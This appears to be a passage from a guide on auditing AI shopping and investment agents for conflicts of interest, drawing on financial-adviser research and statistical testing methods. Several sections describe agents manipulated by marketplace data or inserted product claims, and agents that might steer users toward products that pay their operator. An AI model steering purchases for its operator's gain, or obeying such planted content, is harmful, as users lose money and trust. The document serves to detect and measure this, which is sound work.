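The hard part is deciding which funds are equivalent. *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019) compares two funds that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One charges 0.17% a year and the other 2.28%, a difference of $1,055 a year on $50,000. Egan warns that even this comparison is open to dispute, because the funds may differ in other ways that investors care about. An auditor should at least check that the cheaper fund was available in the user's account and had similar tax treatment. If the user already owned the expensive fund, the tax on selling it might exceed the savings.

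Many actively managed funds have no close equivalent, so the auditor needs a rougher comparison. Feng, Li and Liu (2025) report in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* that portfolios chosen by human advisers cost about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable lifecycle (target-date) funds. The difference is about $750 a year on $50,000, though some of it may pay for useful advice.

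The auditor can calculate several other measures from account records. The figures below are for an invented $50,000 account:

| Measure | Calculation | Example | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess fees | Amount held × (fee − fee of the cheapest equivalent) | $30,000 × 0.57% = $171 a year | The cheaper fund was unavailable |
| Dominated products | Amount held × difference in payout from the better version | $5,000 × 2% = $100 a year | The better version had sold out |
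| Idle cash | Cash beyond what the user wants × (money market yield − interest paid) | $5,000 × (4% − 0.5%) = $175 a year | The user will need the money soon |
| Turnover | Purchases or sales, whichever is smaller, divided by the average balance | $25,000 / $50,000 = 50% a year | The user's goals changed |
| Affiliated share | Amount in the operator's own funds divided by the total | $30,000 / $50,000 = 60% | The operator's funds are the cheapest |

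Turnover counts the smaller of purchases and sales so that a user who only deposits money doesn't appear to be trading. To calculate the cost of trading, the auditor multiplies the amount traded by the percentage cost of selling one investment and buying another. If that cost is 0.2%, trading the $25,000 in the example costs the user $50, plus any tax.

An operator that sells the cheapest index funds should have a high affiliated share, so the auditor still needs a counterfactual to measure any loss to users.

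### Mystery shoppers with different portfolios

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors with different kinds of portfolio to financial advisers. Some chased returns, moving their money into whatever had recently done well, which suited the advisers' financial interests. Others held a lot of their employer's shares or already had very cheap index funds, and the advisers stood to gain by persuading them to change their investments.

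A client with too much of one company's stock needs to diversify, so a change can serve both the client and the adviser. A client with low-fee index funds is a better test because that client has little to gain from a change. The advisers pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even when the client arrived with a diversified, low-fee portfolio. They also encouraged clients to chase returns.

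The pattern fits a conflict of interest better than general incompetence, because the advisers' mistakes tended to benefit the advisers. But Mullainathan and colleagues varied the clients' portfolios, not the advisers' pay. Many of the advisers studied by Linnainmaa and colleagues sincerely believed in active management, and advisers with that belief would have given much the same advice.

An auditor can send the same kinds of client to an investing agent in a simulated service, with and without commissions on active funds, to add the missing control.

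### Two versions of the same bond

Dominated products are rare among funds but common among some complex bonds. Egan studied reverse convertibles, which pay fixed interest but may repay the investor in a particular company's shares instead of cash if the share price falls too far.

On June 30, 2008, JPMorgan Chase issued two one-year reverse convertible bonds linked to Microsoft. If Microsoft's share price ever closed below $22.68, both would repay 35.27 shares for every $1,000 invested, with the value capped at the original investment. The bonds cost the same, but one paid 11.25% interest and the other 9.00%. Whatever happened to Microsoft's share price, someone who put $10,000 into the 9.00% bond earned $225 less.

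The bank paid brokers 2.15% for selling the better bond and 3.09% for selling the worse one. Investors bought more than ten times as much of the worse bond.

*Brokers vs. Retail Investors* (Egan, 2014), an earlier version of the study, found over 100 reverse convertibles in such pairs among bonds issued in the United States from 2008 to 2012. When both bonds in a pair were on sale, investors collectively bought 16% more of the dominated one. Switching to the better bond would have raised their risk-adjusted returns by 1.60 percentage points on average. Brokers earned 1.12 percentage points more for selling the dominated bond.

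Ignorance alone does not easily explain these purchases. Even if investors didn't know that a better version existed and came across bonds at random, they should have bought more of the better ones. Investors also had no reason of their own to prefer a bond with a higher commission, because the bank paid the commission. The bonds are therefore more informative than mutual funds, where a higher fee affects both what the broker earns and what the investor pays.

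However, the banks did not set the commissions at random, and some brokers may have had only the worse version to sell. Using an economic model of the market, Egan estimates that aligning brokers' incentives with their clients' would have raised returns by 0.80 percentage points. Searching for a good bond would still have cost an estimated $207 in time and delay for a $10,000 investment. An auditor who finds an agent buying dominated bonds should therefore check whether the agent could have bought the better version and whether it searched for one.

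An auditor can also look for dominance between different types of product. In a letter to FINRA, Vokata (2022) reported on 28,000 structured products, including reverse convertibles, sold to ordinary investors. Their built-in fees averaged 5% to 7% a year, and many of the products were worse in every possible outcome than options that investors could buy on an exchange. An auditor who compared structured products only with one another would miss these better alternatives.

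### Which funds stay on the menu

Many employees in the United States save for retirement through a 401(k) plan. The employer and the company that administers the plan together choose a menu of funds, and employees divide their savings among them. The administrator often manages funds of its own, so it has a reason to put them on the menu and keep them there.

*It Pays to Set the Menu* (Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu, 2016) examined the menus of 2,494 plans between 1998 and 2009. The same fund often appeared in several plans, some run by the fund's own manager and some by other companies. The researchers could therefore compare how administrators treated the same fund when it was theirs and when it was not, which removed most differences in fund quality.

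Plans were much less likely to drop a poorly performing fund if it belonged to their administrator. Among the tenth of funds with the worst returns over the previous three years, plans dropped 25.5% of other companies' funds each year and 13.7% of the administrator's own. Among the best tenth, they dropped about 15% of each.

The affiliated funds that administrators kept despite poor performance underperformed by about 3.96% over the following year, after adjustment for risk and investment style. This suggests that the administrators did not keep them because they knew the funds would recover. Employees generally did not move their money out of poorly performing funds, so the favouritism affected their savings.

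A loss this large is easier to detect from returns. Confirming it in a single portfolio with a tracking error of 5% would take about 13 years, compared with 196 years for a shortfall of 1%. Pool and colleagues could also combine many funds, whose good and bad luck partly cancelled out.

An audit of fees alone would have suggested the opposite, because the administrators' own funds were cheaper on average than the outside funds. This was partly because 13% of their own funds were index funds, compared with 6% of the outside funds. Employers may share the blame, since some might accept a biased menu in return for cheaper administration.

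For an investing agent, the equivalent is to test what it sells. In a simulated market, the auditor gives the agent a portfolio containing a fund that has performed poorly for three years. The auditor runs the test twice, once with the fund belonging to the agent's operator and once with it belonging to a rival. An agent that chooses new funds impartially might still be slow to sell the operator's.

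### Cash in Schwab's automated portfolios

Automated advice does not remove these conflicts. Feng and colleagues point out that robo-advisers, which build and manage portfolios by algorithm, often favour funds issued by the company that runs them. Robo-advisers may also earn money from order routing, lending out clients' securities or revenue shared by affiliated companies.

An adviser can also earn income from the cash in clients' portfolios. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) describes how Charles Schwab earned money from a robo-adviser that charged no advisory fee. Schwab kept part of each portfolio in cash and moved it to its own bank, which lent it out. The bank kept the difference between the interest it charged borrowers and the interest it paid clients.

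From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab's disclosures stated that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. According to the SEC, Schwab actually based the amount on how much money it wanted to make. Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions, the cash would lower clients' returns for the same risk. When other investments outperformed cash, the loss could be about as large as an advisory fee, according to the SEC order quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022).

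Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay about $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. The total included about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty. Schwab replied that holding cash had allowed it to offer clients advice without an advisory fee, according to Retirement Income Journal's *Robo advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*.

Schwab's reply has some merit. The $5,000 of idle cash in the table costs the user $175 a year. A rival service that keeps no idle cash but charges 0.30% of the $50,000 would cost $150, so the "free" service is only $25 more expensive. The $175 figure assumes that the user could get a 4% yield elsewhere without additional risk. Comparing the cash with shares would exaggerate the loss in a good year for the stock market and hide it in a bad one.

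An outside auditor could have measured the cash, the interest and the better rates available elsewhere, and shown that the cash allocation cost clients money and benefited Schwab. But the evidence that Schwab knew about the cost came from its internal analyses. This is the clearest case in this area of an automated service whose portfolios reflected a conflict of interest, although the SEC charged Schwab over what it failed to tell clients, not over the cash itself.

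### Profitable trades for favoured accounts

An operator that trades for many accounts may buy shares in one block and decide later which accounts receive them. This allows cherry-picking, in which the operator waits to see which purchases have gained, assigns those to favoured accounts, perhaps including its own, and leaves the losing ones to other users.

Suppose an operator makes one purchase a day for 20 days and assigns each to an account that evening. By the time they are assigned, 10 of the purchases have risen in value and 10 have fallen. The operator assigns 8 purchases to its own account, and 7 of those have risen.

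If the operator ignored the results, each of the 125,970 ways to select 8 purchases from the 20 would be equally likely. The auditor counts the selections with 7 gains and 1 loss by multiplying the 120 ways to choose 7 of the 10 gains by the 10 ways to choose a loss, which gives 1,200. Another 45 selections contain 8 gains.

P(7 or more gains) = (1,200 + 45) / 125,970 ≈ 1.0%

This is suspicious but could still be luck. A milder pattern across more trades would be far more convincing. If half of 200 purchases had gained, and the operator's account had received 80 of the 200, including 56 that gained, the probability of getting that many gains by chance would be less than 1 in 100,000. Cherry-picking is much easier to detect than a poor choice of funds, because the auditor compares trades made under the same market conditions and the operator already knows which trades have gained when allocating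 them.

Counting gains treats a profit of $1 like a profit of $1,000. To include the amounts, the auditor can have a computer shuffle the purchases among the accounts, say 9,999 times, while keeping the number that each account received on each day. If the operator's account does at least as well in 4 of the shuffles as it really did, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.05%. Similar shares bought on the same day tend to rise and fall together, so the auditor should shuffle those purchases as a group.

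A tiny probability makes luck an unlikely explanation, but there are other innocent ones. The operator's account may follow a different strategy or receive riskier shares that happened to do well during the audit. The most useful additional record is the time at which the operator assigned each purchase. If it always assigned purchases before trading, it could not have known which ones would gain. The test is unnecessary when an agent places each order directly in one customer's account, because the operator then has no purchases to assign.

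### What audits of language models have found

The four recent studies below audited the investment advice of language models. None gave the model an operator that earned money from its recommendations, so none could show that a conflict of interest changed the advice. They did find other faults that an auditor could mistake for the effects of such a conflict.

The first fault is a preference for famous products. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 16,200 requests, repeating each request five times per model, for 567,000 samples. The requests varied in budget, investment term, risk tolerance and other details. The models repeatedly favoured the same products, including shares in Apple and Microsoft, and asking them to avoid bias did not solve the problem.

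Zhi and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when every product receives the same amount and approaches 1 when a few receive nearly everything. The average was 0.93. Nobody had paid for the recommendations, so this bias has no known beneficiary. The models may simply have been trained on more text about Apple than about smaller companies. The models are old, with GPT-4o among the newest.

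The Gini index is a poor measure of steering because it does not compare the recommendations with what would be good for the user. A model that recommended shares in proportion to each company's market value would also get a high score. The version in this study counts only products that a model recommended at least once, so an agent that recommended only its operator's own fund would score 0, as if it had no bias.

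Another fault is that models base their advice on very little of what they know about the client. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four OpenAI models build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from a list of 20 products. They then trained simpler statistical models to predict the recommendations from the clients' characteristics. For most of the OpenAI models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, while income contributed little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used the other information more evenly.

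There is no agreement on how much weight each characteristic should get, but someone who needs the money in two years should probably not get the same portfolio as someone saving for 30 years. Ignoring such differences is another bias that benefits no one. Letting the models search the web made their portfolios more diversified, but three of the four then gave different clients more similar advice. Similar portfolios across users are therefore weak evidence that an operator is promoting particular funds.

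An operator could exploit this dependence on a single answer. If its funds for adventurous investors charge higher fees than its others, it could word the risk question so that more users appear adventurous. The agent would then recommend expensive funds while following each user's stated preference exactly.

People do not always give the same answer to a question, even when nobody influences them. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used an American survey in which 41% of respondents answered the same risk question differently two years later. They gave seven models two versions of each of 800 real households' profiles, changing only that answer.

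For the households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model, or $12,000 to $17,500 on a $50,000 portfolio. Repeating an identical request moved the recommendation by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation in the models' output was not the main cause.

These swings show instability, but Bakshi and colleagues did not measure whether it harmed anyone. Some people's attitudes to risk had probably changed, especially since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys. Human advisers who relied on the same answer would have the same problem. In a scripted test, asking the client one clarifying question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected the answer. Merely telling the models that the answer was unreliable had the side effect of raising the recommended share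 of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients unwilling to take any risk.

An auditor who tests the effect of a commission on investment advice therefore has to hold the risk answer fixed.

Barbieri and colleagues tested whether the models' advice would work as actual orders. In one scenario, the user had $900 to invest and the broker charged $2.50 for each $1,000, or part of $1,000, in an order. One order therefore cost $2.50, but two orders of $450 cost $5. The auditor can identify this mistake by arithmetic, without knowing how the investments performed later.

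Across 24 deliberately difficult scenarios, GPT-5.5 gave valid orders in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 53%. GPT-5.5 split orders wastefully or made them too small to justify the fee, while Opus 4.8 often failed to state any amounts. Explaining the rules in words barely helped, but supplying the completed fee calculations raised the rates to 100% and 99%.

The study found calculation errors and unfinished answers, but no evidence of a conflict of interest. However, an operator that collected the trading fees would profit from the same errors. It might have little reason to fix an agent that split orders too often, even if it had never told the agent to split them.

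An auditor can test directly for a conflict of interest by offering the agent a cheap and an expensive fund that follow the same index, and changing only whether the agent's operator owns the expensive one.

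## Plan the sample size and keep false alarms under control

Before running such an experiment, the auditor has to decide how many purchases to include. Suppose the auditor runs each request with and without a commission, and records how much more the agent pays when there is a commission, as a percentage of the price it pays without one. This overpayment has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across requests, and the auditor wants to detect an average overpayment of 2%.

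The average over n pairs has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation. At the 5% level, the auditor reports steering if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. An estimate has an 80% chance of landing no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value. For 80% power, the true average δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors above zero:

δ = 2.8 × σ / √n

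Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = (2.8 × σ / δ)² = (2.8 × 15 / 2)² = 441 pairs

The same formula produced the 196 years for fund returns. Detecting an overpayment half as large takes four times as many pairs, or 1,764. By the first equation, an auditor who can collect only 100 pairs would reliably detect overpayments of 4.2% or more.

The auditor has to estimate the standard deviation from a pilot, and a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. If 30 pilot pairs have a standard deviation of 15, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 20, so the auditor might need between 280 and 800 pairs.

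### Purchases that are not independent

Like McNemar's test, the formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but ten purchases of the same coffee machine are not independent because they involve the same few shops. If the auditor makes m purchases per product and overpayments on the same product have a correlation of ρ, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With ten purchases per product and a correlation of 0.2, the auditor needs 2.8 times as many pairs, or about 1,235 instead of 441, spread over 124 products. Making more purchases of each product reduces the number of products needed, but at this correlation the auditor will always need at least 89.

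Ignoring this clustering makes results look far more certain than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that, for a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one that treated every question as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would do so 24% to 43% of the time.

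Repeated runs of one request are not independent either. Suppose that, of the example's variance of 15² = 225, 81 comes from lasting differences between requests and 144 from the model's randomness. If the auditor runs each request K times with the commission and K times without, and averages the results, the variance falls to 81 + 144/K. Four repeats reduce it to 117, so the auditor needs 230 requests instead of 441, but 920 pairs of runs instead of 441. Repeats are worthwhile when requests are hard to write and runs cost little. If every purchase costs money, new requests are better value. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting an agent's accuracy together with how much of the variance comes from tasks and how much from runs.

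Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how much its output varies), because this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the differences between questions. An auditor who lowered it would be testing a different agent from the one users have.

### Extreme prices

Suppose the agent once buys a €2,000 laptop with the commission and a €500 one without it, an overpayment of 300%. In a sample of 441 pairs, this one purchase raises the average by 0.7 percentage points and nearly doubles the variance, and with it the number of pairs the auditor needs. Several methods cope better with such values:

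| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered bootstrap | Redraws whole products at random, with replacement, thousands of times and uses the spread of the averages as the interval | Unreliable with few products, or if the sample happens to contain no extreme purchases |
| Permutation test | Randomly swaps the "commission" and "no commission" labels, a whole product at a time, and counts how often the shuffled average is as large as the real one | Gives a p-value but not the size of the loss |
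| Rank test | Replaces each overpayment with its rank by size | Ignores how many euros users lose |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest 5% of overpayments before averaging | Can discard the harm itself |

The last weakness is serious. Suppose an agent charges 98% of users the right price and the other 2% double. Its average overpayment is 2%, with a standard deviation of 14%, much like the agent in the example, but its trimmed mean is zero. The auditor should therefore always report the ordinary average too, and check the largest overpayments by hand to separate recording errors from real losses.

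### Many categories, many chances to be wrong

An auditor may want to know whether an agent steers users in particular product categories. If the agent steers nobody and the auditor tests 40 categories at the 5% level, the tests will produce two false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a category needs a p-value below 0.125%. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged categories that are innocent. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of its rank × 5% / 40. It then finds the last category whose p-value is within its limit, and flags that category and all those ranked above it. In an invented audit,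 the six smallest p-values are:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.125% | 0.250% |
| 3 | 0.30% | 0.125% | 0.375% |
| 4 | 0.46% | 0.125% | 0.500% |
| 5 | 0.61% | 0.125% | 0.625% |
| 6 | 2.10% | 0.125% | 0.750% |

Bonferroni flags two categories and Benjamini-Hochberg flags five. Bonferroni is stricter, so it suits a public accusation, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a list of categories to investigate further. The stricter limit also requires more data. Detecting a 2% overpayment in one category takes about 930 pairs with Bonferroni instead of 441. With either method, the auditor has to count every test they ran. The software library *evalci* (2026) enforces this by correcting for all the comparisons, including any the user might not want to report.

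A permutation test can handle clustering and multiple testing together. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) had one model recommend trips while trying to maximise commission and another play the traveller, with a fixed rule deciding whether the traveller accepted. Liu compared the sales messages with plain factual ones under 36 versions of the rule. To correct for testing 36 versions, Liu swapped the sales and factual labels of whole scenarios 1,000 times and recorded the largest of the 36 effects each time. With one traveller model, fewer than 0.1% of the shuffles produced an effect as large as the largest real one. With a second traveller model, 0.8% did.

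The auditor should also decide beforehand what counts as a pair. Liu's main analysis used 143 pairs, but stricter matching of the same data produced 409 pairs and different effect sizes.

### Harm to a small group

A low average failure rate can hide serious harm to a few users. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulated a system that was allowed to fail in at most 5% of cases. The system failed in 2% of cases for most users but in 15% for a group that made up 1% of the traffic. An audit of 400 cases passed the system 85% of the time. An audit of 1,600 cases passed it almost every time, because the overall failure rate was below 5%.

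If a group of users, such as people buying medical equipment or shopping in a second language, has a failure rate of only 2%, the auditor needs 312 cases from that group to have an 80% chance of confirming that it is safe. If the group makes up 1% of traffic, random sampling would require about 31,200 cases. In a simulated shop, the auditor can instead write 312 requests typical of the group. The auditor needs to name the groups in advance, because some group will look badly treated by chance if the auditor searches through enough of them.

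### Check the results as they arrive

An auditor who monitors a live agent will want to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary test, checking repeatedly for that point raises the false alarm rate. Five checks at the 5% level as the data accumulate give about a 14% chance of a false alarm, and 50 checks give about 32%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false alarm is eventually certain if the auditor never stops checking.

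Liu's experiment included one such extra look. With the second traveller model, only five pairs changed under the main version of the rule, all toward accepting the trip. Five coin tosses all land on the same side 6.25% of the time, so no result with five changes could have been significant at the 5% level. Liu then enlarged the sample to 270 pairs, found eight changes in the same direction and reported a p-value of 0.8%. That would be significant even at the 2.5% level, which is what each look would get if two had been planned and the 5% split evenly between them, but the second look was unplanned.

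Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that allows any number of looks. They designed it to detect whether a model treats two groups of people differently, but it also works for an agent with and without a commission. The auditor bets imaginary money against the claim that the commission makes no difference:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each pair of runs, choose a stake λ between −1 and 1, using only the results of earlier pairs.
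3. Score the pair d = 1 if the agent bought the favoured option only with the commission, −1 if it did so only without it, and 0 otherwise.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ × d.
5. Report an effect if the wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Otherwise continue, or stop for any reason.

If the commission has no effect, scores of 1 and −1 are equally likely, so every bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. A gambler who plays only fair games has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 into 20, however long they play. (Statisticians call the wealth an e-value.)

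The short run below uses a constant stake of 0.5 and leaves out pairs that score 0, because they do not change the wealth.

| Switch | Direction | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toward the favoured option | 1 × 1.5 = 1.50 |
| 2 | Toward | 1.50 × 1.5 = 2.25 |
| 3 | Away | 2.25 × 0.5 = 1.13 |
| 4 | Toward | 1.13 × 1.5 = 1.69 |
| … | … | … |
| 16 | Toward (13 toward and 3 away so far) | 1.5¹³ × 0.5³ = 24.3 |

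The wealth passes 20 at the sixteenth switch, so the auditor can stop there. The earlier McNemar's test example had 38 switches in 200 pairs. At that rate, sixteen switches would take about 84 pairs.

With a constant stake of 0.5, the auditor tends to lose money unless at least 63% of the switches go toward the favoured option, so a weaker bias could go undetected. Chugg and colleagues instead start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each result. The stake can become negative, so the test can also detect a shift away from the favoured option. On credit, census and insurance data, their test almost always needed fewer observations than repeated permutation tests with the same false alarm rate.

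The scores must have fixed limits, or one bad result could leave the auditor in debt. To bet on overpayments, the auditor can cap them at 100% in either direction. The bets must also be independent, so where purchases come in clusters, the auditor should bet once per product on its average score. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) treats groups of related test items the same way.

For 40 categories, the auditor can play 40 separate games and require a wealth of 40 × 20 = 800 before flagging any category, which is equivalent to a Bonferroni correction. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) draws on e-BH, a more lenient method that applies the Benjamini-Hochberg idea to e-values. With e-BH, the auditor could flag five categories if each had reached a wealth of 160.

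Zhou and colleagues extend betting to audits that look for badly served groups. The auditor can choose each new test case based on earlier results, and sometimes reaches a conclusion after only 20 cases. Finding such a group proves there is a problem, but one may still exist if the search finds none, unless the search method is good enough to find any such group eventually.

### Show that steering is below a limit

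Because a small audit can easily miss steering, a claim of loyalty needs an equivalence test, which assumes that steering exceeds a stated limit until the data show otherwise. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, use such a test for insurance prices, with three possible verdicts. A company passes if the whole confidence interval is within the limit, fails if the whole interval is outside it, and otherwise gets "insufficient information". With a limit of 1% on the average overpayment and a standard deviation of 15%, four audits might turn out like this:

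| Pairs | Average overpayment | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 441 | 2.5% | 1.3% to 3.7% | Fail |
| 441 | 0.3% | −0.9% to 1.5% | Insufficient information |
| 1,390 | 0.2% | −0.5% to 0.9% | Pass |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% to 0.7% | Pass |

An ordinary test would find nothing in the second and third audits, but only the third supports a claim that steering is small. In the fourth, the agent almost certainly does cost its users money, though less than the limit allows. (A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error at each end. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter.)

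For steering, only the upper end of the interval matters. If the agent is truly loyal, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing is:

n = ((1.645 + 0.84) × σ / (limit − true overpayment))² = (2.485 × 15 / 1)² ≈ 1,390

An agent with a true overpayment of 0.5% would need four times as many pairs to pass, although it too is within the limit.

Statistics cannot determine the limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares the choice to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. Even a 1% limit would allow users to lose €5 million on 10 million purchases of €50 each. The auditor should set the limit before seeing the data, since an operator could otherwise argue for whichever limit its agent meets. Alternatively, the auditor can report the tightest limit that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different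 kind of test. For the second audit in the table, that limit is 1.5%.

The auditor can also bet that steering is below the limit by multiplying the wealth by 1 + λ × (limit − d), where the stake λ is positive. If steering is at or above the limit, these bets lose money or break even on average, so a wealth of 20 is good evidence that steering is below the limit.

### When the agent changes

All these calculations assume that the agent stays the same throughout the test. An update can change what it buys, as happened during the ACES study by Allouah and colleagues, so purchases made before an update may not show how the agent behaves now.

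Outsiders often cannot tell when this happens. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Only two publicly listed which version each general model name currently referred to, and none let outsiders verify that the model they received was the one in the published safety tests. DeepSeek used one name for ten successive releases over 19 months.

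*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model services hourly for more than four months. Its results for nine providers include 37 detected changes, nearly one per service per year, but none in OpenAI's 19 services. A shopping agent may change more often, because its operator can also alter its instructions, its tools or the shops it searches.

To limit the effect of updates, the auditor can run the two halves of each pair back to back, so that an update rarely falls between them. Repeating a fixed set of requests every day can reveal an update. The most useful requests are close calls, where a small change in the agent is likely to alter its choice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses a similar idea to detect changes from a model's output alone, using few tokens. If the old version is still available, the auditor can compare the two versions directly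 with the betting test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), which ignores differences below a chosen tolerance.

Chugg and colleagues' test keeps its false alarm guarantee when the agent changes, because it tests the claim that there was no effect at any time. A wealth of 20 would therefore show that the commission affected some version of the agent, but not necessarily the current one. To test the current version, the auditor has to analyse that version's purchases separately.

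Retesting every version gives a bad one more chances to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of retesting, in which 70% of versions were acceptable and the rest failed just often enough to be unacceptable. Three rules for the permitted error gave these results:

| Permitted chance of passing a bad version | Acceptable versions that passed | Simulations in which a bad version passed | Bad versions as a share of those that passed |
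|---|---|---|---|
| Halved after each test | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 5% in every test | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Grows after each pass and shrinks after each failure | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

deVadoss favours the third rule over a constant 5%, because it guarantees a low share of bad versions among those that pass, even if most versions are bad. In this simulation, however, the constant 5% did better on all three measures. Halving protects users best, but after about fifteen tests almost no version could pass, however good it was. Under any of the rules, an operator that updates its agent every month would need a new audit every month, with about 1,390 pairs each time to show that the average overpayment is below 1%.

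## Decide what the result supports

With enough purchases, an auditor can establish that an agent's users lose money, but the operator's income is only one possible cause. The auditor has to consider five explanations, and several may be true of the same agent:

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Mistakes benefit paying and non-paying sellers alike | Count mistakes in each direction, and measure the loss where nobody earns anything |
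| Brand preference learned in training | The agent picks the same brand whoever pays | Swap the names and keep everything else the same |
| Manipulation by the marketplace | The loss depends on the page or data the agent receives | Replay the request with a neutral page or clean data |
| A trade-off the auditor did not measure | Users do at least as well with the agent's choice | Check how the purchases turned out |
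| The operator's incentive | The loss grows with the commission and shrinks when the commission ends | Compare commission rates, and compare purchases before and after a change in terms |

### Mistakes that nobody paid for

Agents can overpay even when no sponsor influences them. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment by Wadi and Ma with eight language models in a simulated shop. The models were less likely to choose the lowest unit price when the request was vague and inspecting product details carried an artificial cost. Real operators face a similar cost for every page their agents read.

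If an agent's mistakes are merely careless, they should not favor shops that pay commission. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 requests, each with five offers for the same product. The cheapest shop pays no commission, and one of the other four does. The agent misses the cheapest offer 120 times. If commissions had no influence, about 30 of those mistakes should benefit the paying shop. If 66 of them do, chance is not a plausible explanation.

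Something other than the operator's incentive could still explain the result. The marketplace may have influenced the agent, as in *CAVEAT*, where agents with no stake in the sale mostly bought what the marketplace favoured. Or the paying shop may show its full price on the first page while the others show theirs only after another click, which would lead a careless agent to choose the paying shop too often.

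To test for outside manipulation, the auditor can replay the request without the suspect material. *Sell Me This Stock* did this with investment advice, running the same 23-turn conversations on eight models with clean and with manipulated market data. With the manipulated data, the models' recommendations did not match the client's risk profile in 65% to 99% of turns. The usual quality scores barely changed because they measure only relevance, not risk. In shopping, the suspect material may be a single sentence. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) gave models a choice between two products and added one sentence to one product's description, such as a claim that it was popular. An auditor can delete such a sentence and see whether the agent's choice changes.

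Incompetence is also a less likely explanation for an agent's poor choices if it chooses well once the user insists. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' flight experiment on twelve models and found that a short prompt from the user was enough to stop the sponsored recommendations. Since the models could find the cheaper flight when prompted this way, their earlier choices were not due to a lack of skill.

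### Losses that grow with the commission

If commissions cause the loss, larger commissions should usually cause larger losses. In an invented audit, the auditor groups purchases by the highest commission that any of the available shops paid:

| Highest commission on offer | Average overpayment |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 15% | 2.6% |

Users overpay by 0.9% even when no shop pays the operator, and this is a reasonable estimate of the cost of ordinary mistakes. Each additional percentage point of commission adds about 0.12% to the price. Where the commission is 15%, users overpay by 2.6%, and the auditor can attribute at most 1.7 percentage points of that to the commission.

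Even that may be too much, because shops don't set commissions at random. Clothing shops might pay higher commissions than electronics shops, and clothing prices might also vary more, so a careless agent would lose its users more money there. The auditor should therefore compare results for the same product at different commission rates. The auditor also has to check that links in the commission-free group pay no commission. Of the advertisements that Pouryousef and colleagues found in agents' tools, 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure they looked for, so an auditor could easily mistake a paid link for an unpaid one.

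*What Do Consumers' Fund Flows Maximize?* (Christoffersen, Evans and Musto, 2013) compared American mutual funds that paid brokers different amounts. Fund companies had to disclose what they paid brokers, including the brokers' share of the load, a sales charge that investors pay. They also made revenue-sharing payments, in effect paying brokers to offer their funds. According to Investment Executive, funds that paid brokers more from the load attracted more new money and then performed worse. Both effects were stronger when the broker was independent of the fund company.

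The poor performance is evidence against the idea that brokers recommended the funds that paid them more because of some unmeasured merit. If they had, those funds should not have done worse afterwards. However, the researchers found no such link between revenue sharing and performance, so an auditor who finds that payments shift an agent's choices should not assume that every kind of payment also costs users money.

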